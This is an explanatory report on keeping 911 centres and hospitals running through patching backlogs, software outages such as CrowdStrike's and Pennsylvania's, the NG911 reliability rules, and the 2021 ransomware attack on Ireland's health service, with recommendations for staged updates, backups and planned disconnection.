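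Delays grow before the hospital reaches its limit. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026) uses a standard result for queues with random arrivals and random repair times. The average time from joining the queue to being fixed is 1/(*μ* − *a*), where *μ* is the number of flaws the hospital can fix each month and *a* is the number that arrive. If the hospital can fix 50 a month, the average is three days when 40 arrive, six days when 45 arrive, and a month when 49 arrive. A hospital with enough staff to keep up with new flaws can therefore still be far too slow, and it needs spare capacity to fix them quickly.

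Ranking the flaws can make the hospital's workload manageable. If its flaws resembled those at the agency CISA analysed, 60% of the 80 could wait for the next upgrade, leaving 32 a month, well within its capacity of 50. If only 30% could wait, 56 would remain and the backlog would still grow by 6 a month. Even then, if eight of the 80 were urgent and staff always did those first, the average urgent repair would take about 17 hours, by the same formula with only those eight counted as arrivals.

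This works only if staff rank flaws correctly. If they wrongly defer one urgent flaw in ten, about ten a year go to the back of a queue that may never clear. Faghani expects such mistakes to become more common as the workload grows. In the model, ranking quality is 1/(1 + *γ*(*L* − 1)) when *L*, the number of flaws arriving divided by the number staff can assess, exceeds 1. The constant *γ* sets how sharply quality falls with overload. If 80 flaws arrive, staff can assess 40 and *γ* is 1, quality falls by half and the model doubles the danger from every open flaw. The formula is an assumption, though a reasonable one.

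Rating the flaws is itself a lot of work. Garrity's *Helping Federal Agencies Meet CISA’s Accelerated Remediation Timelines* found that CISA had rated only 45.8% of recorded flaws for automation and impact. Garrity's company sells the missing ratings. A hospital without them would have to assess about 43 of its 80 flaws itself. It could save time by copying FedRAMP, which tells suppliers to assume that an attack can be automated unless they have evidence that it can't.

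The hospital can also reduce the number of urgent flaws by taking machines off the public internet. Tenable's *How CISA BOD 26-04 redefines vulnerability management metrics for security leaders* estimates that this moves 76.7% of a machine's flaws to a longer deadline. Tenable sells tools for finding exposed machines, but the directive's table supports the general point. On an unexposed machine, a flaw outside the catalogue never has a deadline shorter than 60 days, and only one combination of answers still requires repair within three days.

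### When only the attackers speed up

The hospital example leaves out the attackers. *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Yun, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026) includes them by letting a flaw leave the queue when staff patch it or when someone exploits it. In its example without AI, attackers exploit 2.06 flaws per unit of time. If AI quadruples the speed at which flaws appear, attackers work and defenders patch, that number rises to 8.24, although the share of flaws exploited stays the same. If the defenders alone stay at their old speed, it rises to 13.23.

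These numbers don't quite add up. In the first case, five flaws arrive per unit of time, but 2.06 are exploited and at most 2.5 are patched, which accounts for at most 4.56. The pattern is more reliable than the values, but it depends on AI keeping the supply of new flaws four times as high indefinitely. Faghani distinguishes that case from a one-off surge, in which AI exhausts a program's old flaws and the work then falls back to the rate at which programmers add new ones. An old dispatch program that rarely changes is probably closer to the surge, while hospital software with monthly releases is closer to the permanent rise.

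Cosandal and colleagues add that fast patching isn't enough if defenders learn about flaws late. In their main model, the expected number of attacks stays finite only if the attackers' growth rate is below both the defenders' rate of discovering flaws and the defenders' spare patching capacity. They also cite a 2026 campaign against PaperCut, a print-management program, in which hundreds of AI agents produced the first successful break-in in under four hours. A three-day patching deadline is too slow for an attack like that, and only a machine that strangers couldn't reach would have been safe.

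Faghani compared faster repair with weaker links between systems in a simulated organisation of 260 systems, where AI found flaws eight times as fast as before. Doubling repair capacity gave a risk score of 0.66, weakening the links by 60% gave 0.83, and doing both gave 0.62. The abstract suggests that weakening links can reduce risk more than faster repair in networks built around a few hubs, but the simulated network was of that kind and faster repair reduced risk more. The data did not come from a real organisation, and weakening links by 60% is far from isolating a system, so the result does not justify leaving a dispatch system connected. It does suggest that a partly separated network still needs prompt patches.

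### CrowdStrike and the Massachusetts firewall

Fast updates have taken down emergency services too. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a flawed update to Falcon, its program for detecting attacks on computers. The update caused a memory error that crashed Windows machines around the world, according to the Center for Internet Security's *Monitoring and Support During the CrowdStrike Falcon Outage*. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but many crashed machines couldn't start properly to receive a correction, so staff had to repair them by hand.

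Alaska's 911 service failed, at least intermittently, for about seven hours starting Thursday evening, according to Anchorage Daily News' *International tech outage ripples into Alaska's 911, airport, hospital and court systems* (2024). Wasilla police had to ask the public to stop making test calls to 911 because the calls were overwhelming dispatchers. In Phoenix, people could still get through, but dispatchers had no internet or computer-aided dispatch, and one described working from cards, according to *9-1-1 Dispatch Centers in Ariz., Alaska Disrupted by Global IT Outage*. Portland, Oregon, also lost its dispatch software overnight, and its call-takers worked by hand until it was restored. The software was back by 6 a.m.

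The effect on hospitals was wider. *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* used internet scans to find hospital services that had stopped responding, and detected downtime at 759 US hospitals. That is more than four times the 163 that ransomware hit from 2016 to 2021 in the Medicare study. Of the nearly 1,100 services affected, about 450 had a role in care. The other 631 (58.5%) had no clinical role or didn't fit any category. The scans couldn't detect internal systems with no internet connection, so the true number is probably higher. They also didn't measure what happened to patients.

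The outage was much shorter than the disruption from a typical attack, though. Hospitals that an attack forces onto downtime procedures stay on them for more than 24 days on average, according to *Resilience in the Face of Disruption*, a commentary on the CrowdStrike failure. Qualys' *How to Meet a 3-Day Remediation SLA* (2026) reports that customers had to undo fewer than 0.1% of 40 million automated patches. To estimate roughly when speed is worth the risk, suppose one patch in 1,000 is faulty and causes a day's outage. Installing a patch at once then causes 0.001 days of downtime on average. Waiting adds 24 days multiplied by the extra chance of such an attack in the meantime, so it is the worse choice if that chance is above one in 24,000.

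An internet-facing machine with a flaw that attackers already use is almost certainly above that line, but a dispatch server with no outside connection may be below it. Qualys sells patching tools, and its figure probably reflects office computers more than dispatch or hospital servers. The estimate also covers only one machine at a time, so it supports patching each machine quickly but not patching them all at once, which would turn a rare fault into a common-mode failure that affects every machine together.

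Security equipment can also cut off callers, as the Massachusetts firewall did in June 2024. A malfunctioning firewall can block everything (failing closed) or let everything through (failing open). On an emergency line, failing closed does the same harm as an attack that takes the line down, so the line needs a second route around the firewall that staff test regularly and can open by hand.

### Staged updates

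The usual way to patch quickly and safely is to release an update in stages, which Action1 calls update rings. A few machines get it first, and the rest follow only if those keep working. Three days is enough for a small centre to do this. The timetable below is an example for a centre with five call-takers.

| Hours after release | Who gets the patch | What staff check |
|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | A test computer with a copy of the dispatch software | It restarts, takes a test call and sends a job to a vehicle |
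| 4–24 | One live position and a few office computers | A full shift of real calls |
| 24–48 | The other four positions, two at a time | Call volumes and error messages |
| 48–72 | The backup system | The main system has run for a day without trouble |

The first stage would have caught the CrowdStrike fault, because the machines crashed almost at once. If the patch crashed two live positions during the second day, and 20 two-minute calls came in an hour, about 2.5% of callers would be blocked because all three remaining call-takers were busy. Slower or partial faults are harder to catch. During the Optus outage, a restarted server would have appeared to be working, so the first check includes a test call.

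Small centres also can't find rare faults on their own. If a patch fails on one computer in 20, a centre would need to try it on about 59 machines to have a 95% chance of seeing the problem. A supplier with hundreds of customers can reach that number by releasing the patch to them in stages. It should put neighbouring centres in different stages so that a bad patch never takes out a centre and its backup together. But attackers can study the patch while later groups still lack it, so the stages should last hours or days rather than weeks.

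Staging has to cover every kind of update. Many CrowdStrike customers had set their computers to stay a version behind, but that setting applied only to the Falcon program. The fault was in one of the small data files that tell Falcon what to look for, which went to everyone regardless of the setting. Buyers of security software can ask for control over both kinds of update, or use a different product on the backup system, although a small county may not have the staff to run two products.

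Staff also need a way to undo an update, called rollback, that works even on a machine that won't start. The simplest method is to keep a spare computer or disk with the previous setup, which staff can swap in without a network. If the update changed how the software stores records, rolling back may lose the calls logged since, so staff need to keep a paper record of those calls until they trust the new version.

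The device that most urgently needs a patch is often one that a centre can't update in stages. A remote-access gateway, for example, is exposed to the internet, and a small county may have only one. The safest choice is usually to switch it off until staff have installed and tested the patch. Technicians and suppliers lose their remote login for a day, but the shutdown doesn't affect callers. The directive allows for this by changing its deadlines when an agency takes a system off the internet, and FedRAMP accepts measures that stop attackers from automating an attack or reaching the flaw.

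### Devices that nobody can patch

Wiley also objects that CISA's guidance offers no solution for flaws that have no patch. CISA tells agencies to contact it when they have severe difficulty installing a patch, but a private hospital with an old scanner has to find its own solution. The manufacturer may have stopped writing updates or gone out of business, and hospital staff usually can't safely alter the software themselves.

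The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, asks manufacturers to plan for this before a device goes on sale. Its guidance covers security design, testing, labelling and plans for managing flaws found later. Bloomberg Government's *FDA Cyber Guidance Sets Priorities for Medical Device Companies* (2026) reports that the FDA updated the guidance early in 2026 and that its recommendations aren't binding. The guidance deals with applications to sell new devices, so it does little for equipment hospitals already own.

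For those devices, the hospital can put a small firewall in front of each one or each group and allow only the connections the devices need. A scanner has to receive its list of patients and send images to the archive, but it doesn't need email or web access. Staff can switch on the manufacturer's remote servicing link for an hour when an engineer asks for it. An intruder on an office computer then has no direct path to the scanner. The firewall also needs patching, but the hospital can do that without touching the scanner.

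This firewall should fail closed, unlike one on an emergency line. If it blocks everything by mistake, a radiologist can still read images at the machine and phone in the result, as long as the scanner works without the network. Staff should confirm that before an emergency by unplugging its network cable and scanning a test object. Infusion pumps and bedside monitors need the same check, because a device that stops when it loses its connection could harm a patient within minutes. The hospital should replace such a device first, even if it has fewer known flaws than an older one that keeps working without a connection.

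## Next Generation 911: moving emergency calls to internet technology

The CrowdStrike failure spread through one shared program. Under Next Generation 911 (NG911), call centres share much more, because a whole region or state uses one network. This lets one centre answer another's calls, but it can also let a single fault reach every centre.

The move to Next Generation 911 (NG911) is well under way. Forty-two states reported spending money on it in 2024, according to the FCC's 2026 order *Facilitating Implementation of Next Generation 911 Services (NG911); Improving 911 Reliability*, which contains the current reliability rules. Since March 2025, authorities responsible for more than 2,200 call centres, over a third of the national total, have asked carriers to start delivering calls in the new format.

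### How the two networks differ

The older network, which uses selective routers, sets a call's whole path at the start, so a fault anywhere along that path can stop the call.

NG911 sends calls over a shared emergency network, which engineers call an ESInet. A call usually goes through these steps:

1. The carrier sends the call in internet format, or a gateway converts it. The caller's location comes from the carrier's location server and travels with the call.
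2. A firewall at the edge of the emergency network checks the traffic.
3. A map service works out which centre covers the caller's location.
4. A routing program applies rules that the 911 authority has set in advance. The rules can depend on the time of day, the priority of the call, how busy the centre is or whether it is open at all.
5. The call goes to the chosen centre, through another gateway if the centre still has older equipment.

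| | Older network | NG911 |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a centre | Fixed table, based on the caller's number or cell tower | Map of service areas, then rules |
| Caller's location | The centre looks it up in a separate database | Arrives with the call |
| Texts and pictures | Texts at some centres, no pictures or video | Texts, pictures and video on the same network |
| Overload | Preset overflow centre or a busy signal | Any linked centre that the rules allow |
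| Broken line | A second circuit, if someone has built one | Routers look for any working path |
| Equipment | Fairly close to the centres it serves | Can be in another state |

Most places are somewhere between the two designs and depend on gateways that convert calls from one format to the other. The FCC calls the gateways that several carriers share "unambiguous chokepoints".

The firewall in the second step is another chokepoint. In 2024, a firewall in a system supplied by Comtech blocked 911 calls across Massachusetts, and the state worked with the company on the fault, StateScoop reported.

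### What rerouting can do

When Hurricane Helene cut off some call centres in September 2024, North Carolina's network sent their calls to centres outside the damaged area. State officials said they had no reports of undelivered 911 calls and that the storm would have destroyed the old equipment. The rerouting clearly worked, although undelivered calls may go unreported, as the Optus outage showed.

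Washington State has had outages both with and without effective rerouting. In April 2014, errors at a supplier's data centre kept 5,840 calls from properly reaching emergency services, according to The Seattle Medium's *CenturyLink may face penalties for 911 outage*. Most of the violations regulators alleged were for failing to reroute calls automatically and to maintain and manage the system as the law required. In December 2021, a router error at Comtech, by then the state's supplier, disrupted about 20 centres for almost an hour. About half of the 2,000 callers reached the right centre, most of the others reached a different one, and 92 (4.6%) got a busy signal, according to FOX 13 Seattle's *92 calls affected during 911 outage in Washington state*. The two faults were different, so rerouting may not explain all of the improvement.

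Rerouting across state lines is still rare. In February 2025, Fairfax County, Virginia, announced what it called the country's first interstate backup system. The FCC describes tested links of this kind as "the exception rather than the norm".

### A shared flood

Rerouting also spreads the load when someone floods a centre with false calls. In the earlier example, 600 false two-minute calls an hour to a five-person centre gave 77% of real callers a busy signal. Suppose that centre has three neighbours of the same size, each receiving 20 real calls an hour.

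If the four centres aren't linked, about 15 real callers an hour fail to get through in the flooded town and almost none fail elsewhere. If the network pools all 20 call-takers, every caller has a 23% chance of a busy signal, according to the Erlang B formula. The flooded town is much better off, but the total number of real callers who fail across the four towns rises slightly, to about 18 an hour.

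A better rule would let each neighbour accept overflow calls only while at least three of its five call-takers are free. That always leaves two for local callers, who would get a busy signal less than 2% of the time, however large the flood. In the flooded town, a little over 40% of real callers would still fail to get through on each attempt. Across the four towns, fewer than ten real callers an hour would fail to get through, which is better than with either full pooling or no link.

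The rule costs little, but the centres have to agree on it before a flood starts. They also have to protect it, because an intruder who could edit the routing rules could send a whole region's calls to a closed centre.

### A model of three linked centres

Xue and Roy (2021) simulated a similar system in more detail in *Cyber-Physical Queueing-Network Model for Risk Management in Next-Generation Emergency Response Systems*. Their model treats each stage of an emergency call as a queue. Calls arrive at random, pass through the shared network and the centre's gateway, and wait for a call-taker. If a call needs a vehicle, the model assigns the nearest free one.

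Xue and Roy based their example loosely on Charlotte, North Carolina, which didn't yet have NG911. The example has three linked centres with three call-takers each, and receives about 36 requests an hour for eight hours. Three-quarters are ordinary voice calls, and the rest are internet calls, texts, pictures and videos. Without an attack, the model's handling and response times were similar to real data from Charlotte and from Montgomery County, Maryland.

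They then added false internet traffic that used up the system's capacity.

| | No attack | 5-minute attack | 30-minute attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real requests handled | 130 | 129 | 127 |
| Real requests dropped | 0 | 2 | 7 |
| Average time to handle a request | 2.0 min | 2.7 min | 22.5 min |
| Average time until help arrives | 5.5 min | 6.4 min | 26.7 min |

The table seems to cover only the busiest centre, which gets 45% of the requests, or about 130 in eight hours. The longer attack lasts six times as long as the shorter one but adds about 30 times as much handling time.

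An average delay of 20 minutes over an eight-hour period means that the backlog lasts long after the attack stops. If three call-takers cleared the backlog in order, the longest wait would be roughly two hours. Real callers would hang up well before then, so a drop rate of 5.2% is probably much too low. Staff therefore need a way to remove false requests from the queue without losing the real ones.

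Xue and Roy argue that NG911 greatly increases cyber risk because it connects to the wider internet, gives attackers more ways in and links call centres that used to be separate. Their simulation doesn't test that argument. They don't compare linked centres with separate ones or state the size of the attack, and they model the whole emergency network as a single queue because its design wasn't settled. The simulation supports the claim that long attacks do disproportionate harm better than it supports the claim that NG911 is more dangerous than the network it replaces.

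### Pennsylvania, July 2025

Some 911 calls in Pennsylvania began failing at about 2 p.m. on Friday 11 July 2025. The first sign came from Delaware County, where some calls weren't reaching the 911 centre (6abc, *Pennsylvania statewide 911 outage caused by defect in operating system*, 2025). At about 3:25 p.m. the state emergency agency, PEMA, sent an alert to phones and broadcasters telling people to contact their county centre (PEMA, *Shapiro Administration Announces Statewide 911 Outage Has Been Resolved*). The problem continued intermittently for more than eight hours (WPSU, 2025).

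In its preliminary analysis, PEMA attributed the outage to an operating system defect and found no sign of a cyberattack. According to The Bradford Era's *There's no conspiracy* (2025), the supplier, Comtech, sent all its customers an update that another state's system needed, and this triggered the defect in Pennsylvania. On the day of the outage, officials had said they didn't believe a software update was responsible (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). The later account is more likely to be right because it came after an investigation. It also fits PEMA's finding, since the update could have exposed an existing defect.

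Pennsylvania didn't need the update that day, so a staged release would probably have spared it the outage. A second data centre would not have helped if it ran the same operating system. An attacker with an exploit for that system could deliberately cause a similar outage.

The equipment that reroutes traffic can also fail. WCMU (2023) reported that in January 2023, an automatic repair attempt on a network that serves nearly every county in Michigan flooded the network's lines with traffic unrelated to 911. Grand Traverse County lost service for nearly two hours. Gladwin County still received some calls, but dispatchers had trouble understanding the callers.

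### Washington State, June 2026

Nearly a dozen counties in Washington State had 911 problems on the afternoon of 15 June 2026. The main account is Hoodline's *Statewide Glitch Scrambles 911 Across Washington Before Lines Come Back* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of reporting by the TV station KIRO 7. Some callers couldn't get through. In Pierce County, dispatchers could see calls arriving but not the callers' numbers or locations. Counties published backup numbers, and officials told people to go to a fire station if they couldn't reach anyone. Some centres were working again within about two hours, and service was back statewide by the next morning.

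By 16 June, officials hadn't named a cause but were looking at the carriers' routing, a supplier's equipment and a possible configuration error. The outage is therefore weak evidence about software defects or attacks, but it shows how widely one fault can spread. It also shows a weakness in sending location with the call, because a centre can lose both together.

Comtech also supplies Washington, according to the Washington Military Department's *Amended Letter of Agency and Carrier Notification of Change in 911 Services* (2025). A company that runs several states' networks will appear in more outage reports, so this doesn't show that Comtech is worse than its competitors. But as with Vermont's dispatch software, one supplier's mistake can affect many agencies.

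### The FCC's new rules

The FCC wrote its first 911 reliability rules in 2013, after a storm left some call centres without service for hours or days. It designed those rules for telephone circuits. The FCC adopted new rules on 25 June 2026, and they took effect on 10 August.

The new rules cover the companies that run emergency networks and their routing and location services. They also cover intermediaries that collect 911 calls from two or more carriers and deliver them to the emergency network. Several recent outages began between the carriers and the emergency network, a part of the path that the old rules largely missed. One such intermediary says it serves more than 30% of the US population.

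The companies must take reasonable measures to keep 911 working. The FCC's *Small Entity Compliance Guide* (2026) sets out three benchmarks that count as reasonable, though not every company has to meet all three:

- **Physical diversity.** Calls can switch automatically between routes and equipment in different places.
- **Operational integrity.** Equipment has continuous power and switches automatically to a backup somewhere else. Older telephone offices need 24 hours of backup power if they serve a call centre directly and 72 hours if they house a selective router.
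- **Network monitoring.** Automatic alarms, themselves spread over several places, detect faults.

A company can use other measures if they reduce the risk enough. It files a single certification instead of one a year, and updates it within 90 days of discovering a major change. A problem fixed within 90 days doesn't count as a major change, so a backup route could be broken for almost three months without the company having to report it to the FCC in a certification.

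Most of these requirements aren't in force yet. Companies get 18 months to comply, starting from a notice that the FCC issues after another government office approves the paperwork. Even if the FCC had issued that notice on 10 August 2026, the first new certifications wouldn't be due until February 2028. The FCC has already ended the annual certifications, but the 2013 duty to provide reliable service still applies to the companies it covered.

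### What the rules leave out

The biggest omission from the new rules is software defects. NENA, the professional body for 911, told the FCC that they were "the single most common cause of NG9-1-1 failure" and asked for a benchmark on them, but later withdrew the request and asked for a separate investigation. The FCC agreed that the threat was serious but left it to an advisory council and a future proceeding. A company with servers in two distant cities could therefore probably meet all three benchmarks while running the same defective operating system in both, and an outage like Pennsylvania's could happen again.

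The FCC also declined to add a cybersecurity benchmark. Instead, it recommends existing guidance and encourages 911 authorities to put security requirements in their contracts.

The proposed rule would have required companies to eliminate every single point of failure, but the final rule only requires them to reduce the risk reasonably. Network companies argued that the path of internet traffic isn't fixed, so they can't know whether two routes meet in another company's network. That is a fair objection to requiring a guarantee that no such point exists, but it doesn't justify dropping the search. Companies with older circuits must still check every year that their routes are separate, while those with internet routes don't have to. An annual check could have caught the flaw in the Nebraska fibre ring, whose two directions shared one path for 11 years.

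The FCC also declined to set a "five nines" standard. Brian Rosen, the engineer who testified in Nebraska, told the commission that nearly all NG911 contracts promise 99.999% availability, "but we have seen many multi-hour failures". An eight-hour outage uses up the downtime that five nines allows over about 91 years. Rosen's point suggests that the promise is of little use without a penalty for breaking it and an agreed way to count partial outages like Pennsylvania's.

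The monitoring benchmark doesn't require test calls. Operators often monitor internet networks with "heartbeats", small signals that machines exchange at regular intervals. These show that two machines can reach each other, but not that a 911 call will be answered. The newly covered companies also don't have to warn call centres about outages. Suppliers argued that extra warnings would duplicate those that centres already get. That may usually be true, but in Nebraska the centres waited an hour and a half for any warning.

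The reliability rules do not cover carriers or government-run 911 networks. Carriers have a separate duty to deliver 911 calls, but a mistake like the one at Optus would happen in a part of the call path that none of the three benchmarks covers.

NENA, APCO International and several state authorities support the rules because they want reliability built in while the networks are still new. Lumen, Intrado, Comtech and other companies called the rules premature. The FCC was right not to wait, because some of the outages since March 2025 began with a single fibre cut, which the benchmarks address directly. The benchmarks do much less to protect against a fault or an attack that spreads through the software.

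### Does the old network stay as a backup?

The old 911 network partly serves as a backup during the move to NG911. Many calls still pass through selective routers, and the FCC keeps its reliability rules for that equipment. The FCC also refused a request to drop protection for call centres' ordinary office lines, because centres use them when 911 fails. But no rule requires anyone to keep the old network once a state has finished moving to NG911, and the FCC wants companies to retire it "as fast as possible".

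The old network is worth retiring because its equipment is expensive to run and hard to repair, and every gateway between it and the new network is another thing that can break. But people who live where copper phone lines are the only dependable service have more to lose from the change. A separate FCC decision in March 2026 made it easier for phone companies to close copper networks. Washington State officials noted that the warning before a closure could be as short as 15 to 30 days, according to the Washington Military Department's *911 Advisory Committee Meeting Minutes* (2026). They didn't expect direct damage to the state's emergency network, but they worried about the public's access to it.

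The office lines are most worth keeping separate from the emergency network, because the workarounds in Pennsylvania and Washington depended on people reaching a centre without the failed service. The FCC expects centres to replace those lines with internet phone lines that run over the emergency network, and officials in North Carolina have discussed doing this to save money. A centre that does so could lose 911 and its backup number in the same outage.

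The backup can be a copper line, a few mobile phones on a carrier that the emergency network doesn't use, or an internet connection from a different company. NENA recommends that emergency networks keep some routes over the public internet, protected against floods of traffic, but never rely on them alone. Staff should test the backup by switching off the connection to the emergency network and dialling the published backup number from outside.

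## Disconnecting and rebuilding: Ireland's health service and the CI Fortify guidance

In May 2021 Ireland's public health service, the Health Service Executive (HSE), switched off its whole network to stop a ransomware attack, and took more than four months to restore everything. The HSE covers 54 acute hospitals and about 4,000 sites. The main account of the attack is PwC's *Conti cyber attack on the HSE* (2021), an independent review that the HSE's board commissioned.

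### Eight weeks inside the network

On 18 March 2021 an HSE employee opened a malicious Excel file attached to a phishing email. Two weeks later the antivirus program on that computer detected two tools that ransomware gangs often use, but the HSE had set the program to record threats, not block them.

The intruders did little more until 7 May, when they reached the HSE's servers. Over the next five days they got into seven hospitals. This was fairly easy because the national network was "flat", so anyone inside it could move almost freely. The intruders took over administrators' accounts, and at two hospitals they used a well-known flaw that already had a patch.

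Several people noticed signs of the attack. On 10 May one hospital asked its security supplier about alerts on a central server, and the supplier replied that the risk was low because the antivirus program had dealt with the threat. On 12 May a second hospital hired investigators, reset 4,500 passwords and asked the HSE about two suspicious network addresses. Both belonged to HSE servers, but HSE staff wrongly concluded that the hospital was the source of the attack. The HSE's own security supplier also warned of unhandled threats on at least 16 systems. In response, the security team asked colleagues to restart the servers.

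The Department of Health, which is separate from the HSE, received a similar alert on 13 May. It installed detection software on most of its machines and blocked the ransomware on nearly all of them. PwC concludes that the HSE would probably have prevented the widespread encryption if it had responded in the same way. That seems right, since the department and the second hospital both managed to prevent it with little notice. The HSE had more than 70,000 devices, about 15 people in cybersecurity roles, and no senior manager in charge of cybersecurity.

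### Switching everything off

The intruders started encrypting systems at about 1 a.m. on Friday 14 May. Hospitals began reporting failures at 2:50 a.m., and at 5:10 a.m. the HSE's engineers decided to disconnect the national network. By 10 a.m. the HSE was switching off all its systems. It had no realistic way to cut off only the infected parts, because the network had no internal divisions and nobody had rehearsed a partial shutdown. PwC calls the decision the most pragmatic one available.

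The shutdown cut off email, networked phones, patient records, laboratory systems and scans. At least 31 of the 54 hospitals cancelled some services, and five radiotherapy centres stopped treatment. One surgeon rang a family doctor to ask where a patient was, although the patient had already had the operation. Emergency care continued and the ambulance service was unaffected. The online vaccination system, which the HSE had kept separate from its own network, was offline for only a few hours. Services that still used paper records probably coped best.

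One hospital had outside experts check its systems instead of waiting for instructions, and restarted radiotherapy within the first week. PwC reports that the experts found the hospital unaffected, but also lists it among the hospitals with encrypted files, so perhaps only some of its systems were unaffected. A national order to switch off systems therefore needs a quick way for a hospital to show that it can safely switch them back on.

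### Why a free key didn't end the outage

The government refused to pay. On 20 May the attackers posted a link to the decryption key anyway, and the HSE's investigators confirmed the next day that it worked. PwC gives the HSE's progress after that:

| Date in 2021 | Servers decrypted | Applications restored |
|---|---|---|
| 14 June | 47% | 51% |
| 20 July | 94% | 86% |
| 17 August | 100% | 95% |
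| 21 September | 100% | 99% |

*Financial impact of cyber security attack* (2022), by Ireland's Comptroller and Auditor General, compares the HSE with the average victim. The HSE took 57 days to discover the intruders, against an average of 207, but 130 days to restore service, against an average of 70. Its shorter discovery time is weak evidence of good detection, because the HSE discovered the intruders only when they locked its computers.

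The key unlocked files, but intruders could still be in a computer afterward, so every machine had to pass a set of checks before it could rejoin the network. Managers estimated that the ransomware had encrypted 80% of the HSE's systems. Investigators found evidence of encryption on about 2,800 servers and 3,500 workstations, probably an undercount. The HSE eventually recovered more than 87,000 systems, roughly 14 times the number the investigators had counted, so most of the work was on machines with no known encryption.

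The HSE also had no complete list of its own software. While hospitals waited, staff had to work out who owned each of more than 1,000 applications, which server it ran on and sometimes what it was for. The HSE had no offline copies of the network diagrams and no central list of staff contact details. A few technicians held much of the knowledge, so other work had to wait until they were free.

### What to restore first

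The HSE rebuilt its main login system within days, which was the right start because most other systems depend on it. It then worked through seven clinical applications that it had already listed to comply with European security rules. After about a week it switched to restoring whole clinical services. A working laboratory program is of little use if doctors can't log in to order a test or see the result. Hospitals that used their own local software waited longer because national systems came first.

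A standard scheduling rule shows how much the order matters. If one team restores systems one at a time, it does the least total harm by starting with the system that has the highest ratio of harm per day to days of work. Suppose that login already works and three systems remain:

| System | Days to restore | Harm per day while down | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imaging | 2 | 6 | 3 |
| Laboratory | 4 | 8 | 2 |
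| Payroll | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In that order, the total harm is 6 × 2 + 8 × 6 + 1 × 7, or 67. The worst order (payroll, laboratory, imaging) gives 83. Spending a day compiling the list before any work starts adds 15 to either total, because all three systems stay down for another day. In this invented example, a one-day delay adds about as much harm as choosing the worst order. It is therefore better to have a rough list on paper before an attack than to finish a perfect one a week into it.

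### Backups that an intruder can't reach

Without the key, the HSE would have depended on its backups. Some of its online copies were also encrypted, and it made tape copies only occasionally. PwC thinks it highly likely that the HSE would have lost some data permanently and taken considerably longer to recover.

An offline backup, such as a tape or disk in a locked cupboard, is one that an intruder can't change even with full control of the network. It also has to be the right age. If the HSE had kept only the last 30 days of copies, all of them would have dated from after the break-in on 18 March. Restoring from an older copy avoids that problem but loses recent records.

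A call centre can solve this problem by backing up its software and data separately. Dispatch software and its settings change rarely, so the centre can keep several clean copies going back a year, well beyond the 207 days it takes on average to discover an intruder. Call records and patients' medicine lists change daily and need a fresh copy every night. Staff can then rebuild the system from the old software and load the recent data after checking it for anything the intruder added. They should practise this on a spare computer once or twice a year, because an untested backup may not work.

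### What CI Fortify asks for

When the HSE cut itself off, most of its systems couldn't work alone. On 5 May 2026 CISA launched CI (critical infrastructure) Fortify, which asks operators of essential services to prepare to disconnect deliberately and keep operating. Cybersecurity Dive reports that CISA modelled it on Australian advice from 2025 and was responding to warnings that China might sabotage infrastructure during a conflict over Taiwan. CISA tells operators to assume that phone, internet and supplier connections will be unreliable, and that intruders will already have some access to the computers that control equipment.

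CISA says operators should be able to isolate their systems for "weeks to months". *CI Fortify* (2025), from the Australian Signals Directorate, Australia's cybersecurity and electronic intelligence agency, sets the target at three months. It also asks operators to be able to rebuild vital systems completely, because an intruder may have planted something before the connection was cut.

The detailed instructions came on 28 July, when CISA (2026) announced joint guidance with Australia, the FBI and other partners. The Australian Signals Directorate's *CI Fortify* (2026) sets out six steps:

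1. List the vital systems, meaning the smallest set that the essential service needs.
2. List the critical customers, such as military bases and emergency services, and set a measurable target for what they will get, such as gallons of water a day.
3. Group systems by how vital they are and how exposed to attack.
4. Map every connection to the vital systems, including suppliers' remote logins, cloud services and phone companies' lines. Record who owns each one, what it carries and how long the service can do without it.
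5. Build the places to cut. Vital systems shouldn't share switches, servers or storage with anything else. Less obvious links include shared logins, backups and the service that keeps computers' clocks in step.
6. Write a plan that cuts connections in stages, with a trigger for each stage. Test it on all the vital systems at once, since a partial test can miss a dependency, and keep a copy on paper.

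After cutting a connection, staff have to keep checking that nobody restores it by accident. During the Irish recovery, at least one possibly infected machine went back on the network before the HSE's investigators had cleared it.

The agencies wrote this guidance mainly for power, water and similar industries, but ComplexDiscovery's *CISA's CI Fortify Rewrites the Disconnection Playbook for Critical Infrastructure* notes that CISA addresses it to all 16 sectors that the United States counts as critical infrastructure. These include emergency services and health care. The American Hospital Association's *CISA announces initiative to bolster critical infrastructure against nation-state cyberattacks* (2026) recommends it to hospitals. Call centres and hospitals are also critical customers in step 2, so both should ask their power, water and phone companies whether they are on the list.

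### Cutting off a call centre or a hospital

The Australian-led advice includes an example of a staged plan for an imaginary electricity company. A similar plan for emergency services might look like this:

| Stage | Call centre cuts | Hospital cuts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Remote logins by suppliers and managers | Remote logins to records, scanners and laboratory machines |
| 2 | Email, web access and the city or county network | Email, web access, billing and other office systems |
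| 3 | Police databases, neighbours' dispatch software | Other hospitals, family doctors, cloud services |
| 4 | Links between phones, dispatch software and vehicles | Links between wards, laboratory, imaging and pharmacy |
| Never cut | Emergency calls, voice radio, a separate backup phone | An outside phone line and contact with ambulances |

Each stage needs a trigger that a shift supervisor can apply without a meeting. A supplier's warning of a possible break-in could trigger the first stage, and finding a known attack tool on any server could trigger the second. With these triggers, the HSE would have cut its remote logins and office systems by 12 May at the latest, two days before the encryption. That might not have stopped intruders who were already on its servers, but it would have made their work harder and alerted the organisation.

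The Australian-led group accepts that some services can't disconnect completely. It tells their operators to strengthen the boundary, prepare for a rapid rebuild and treat every phone company's line as potentially hostile. Its main remedy for hostile lines is encryption, which protects a private link between two offices but does much less for a call centre, because a call centre has to accept calls from strangers.

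The better protection is to keep an attack that arrives with a call from spreading beyond the phone system. The phones can run on their own equipment, with no connection to dispatch. The call-taker then reads the caller's number and location from the phone screen and types them into the dispatch program.

Retyping takes some time, but much less than working on paper. In the earlier busy-evening example, with five call-takers and 60 calls an hour, an extra 20 seconds a call would raise the share of callers who get a busy signal from 4% to about 6%, compared with 20% on paper. Retyping works only if the dispatch program runs inside the building. A centre whose software runs on a supplier's computers, like Vermont's, loses the program at stage 3 and needs a small local substitute.

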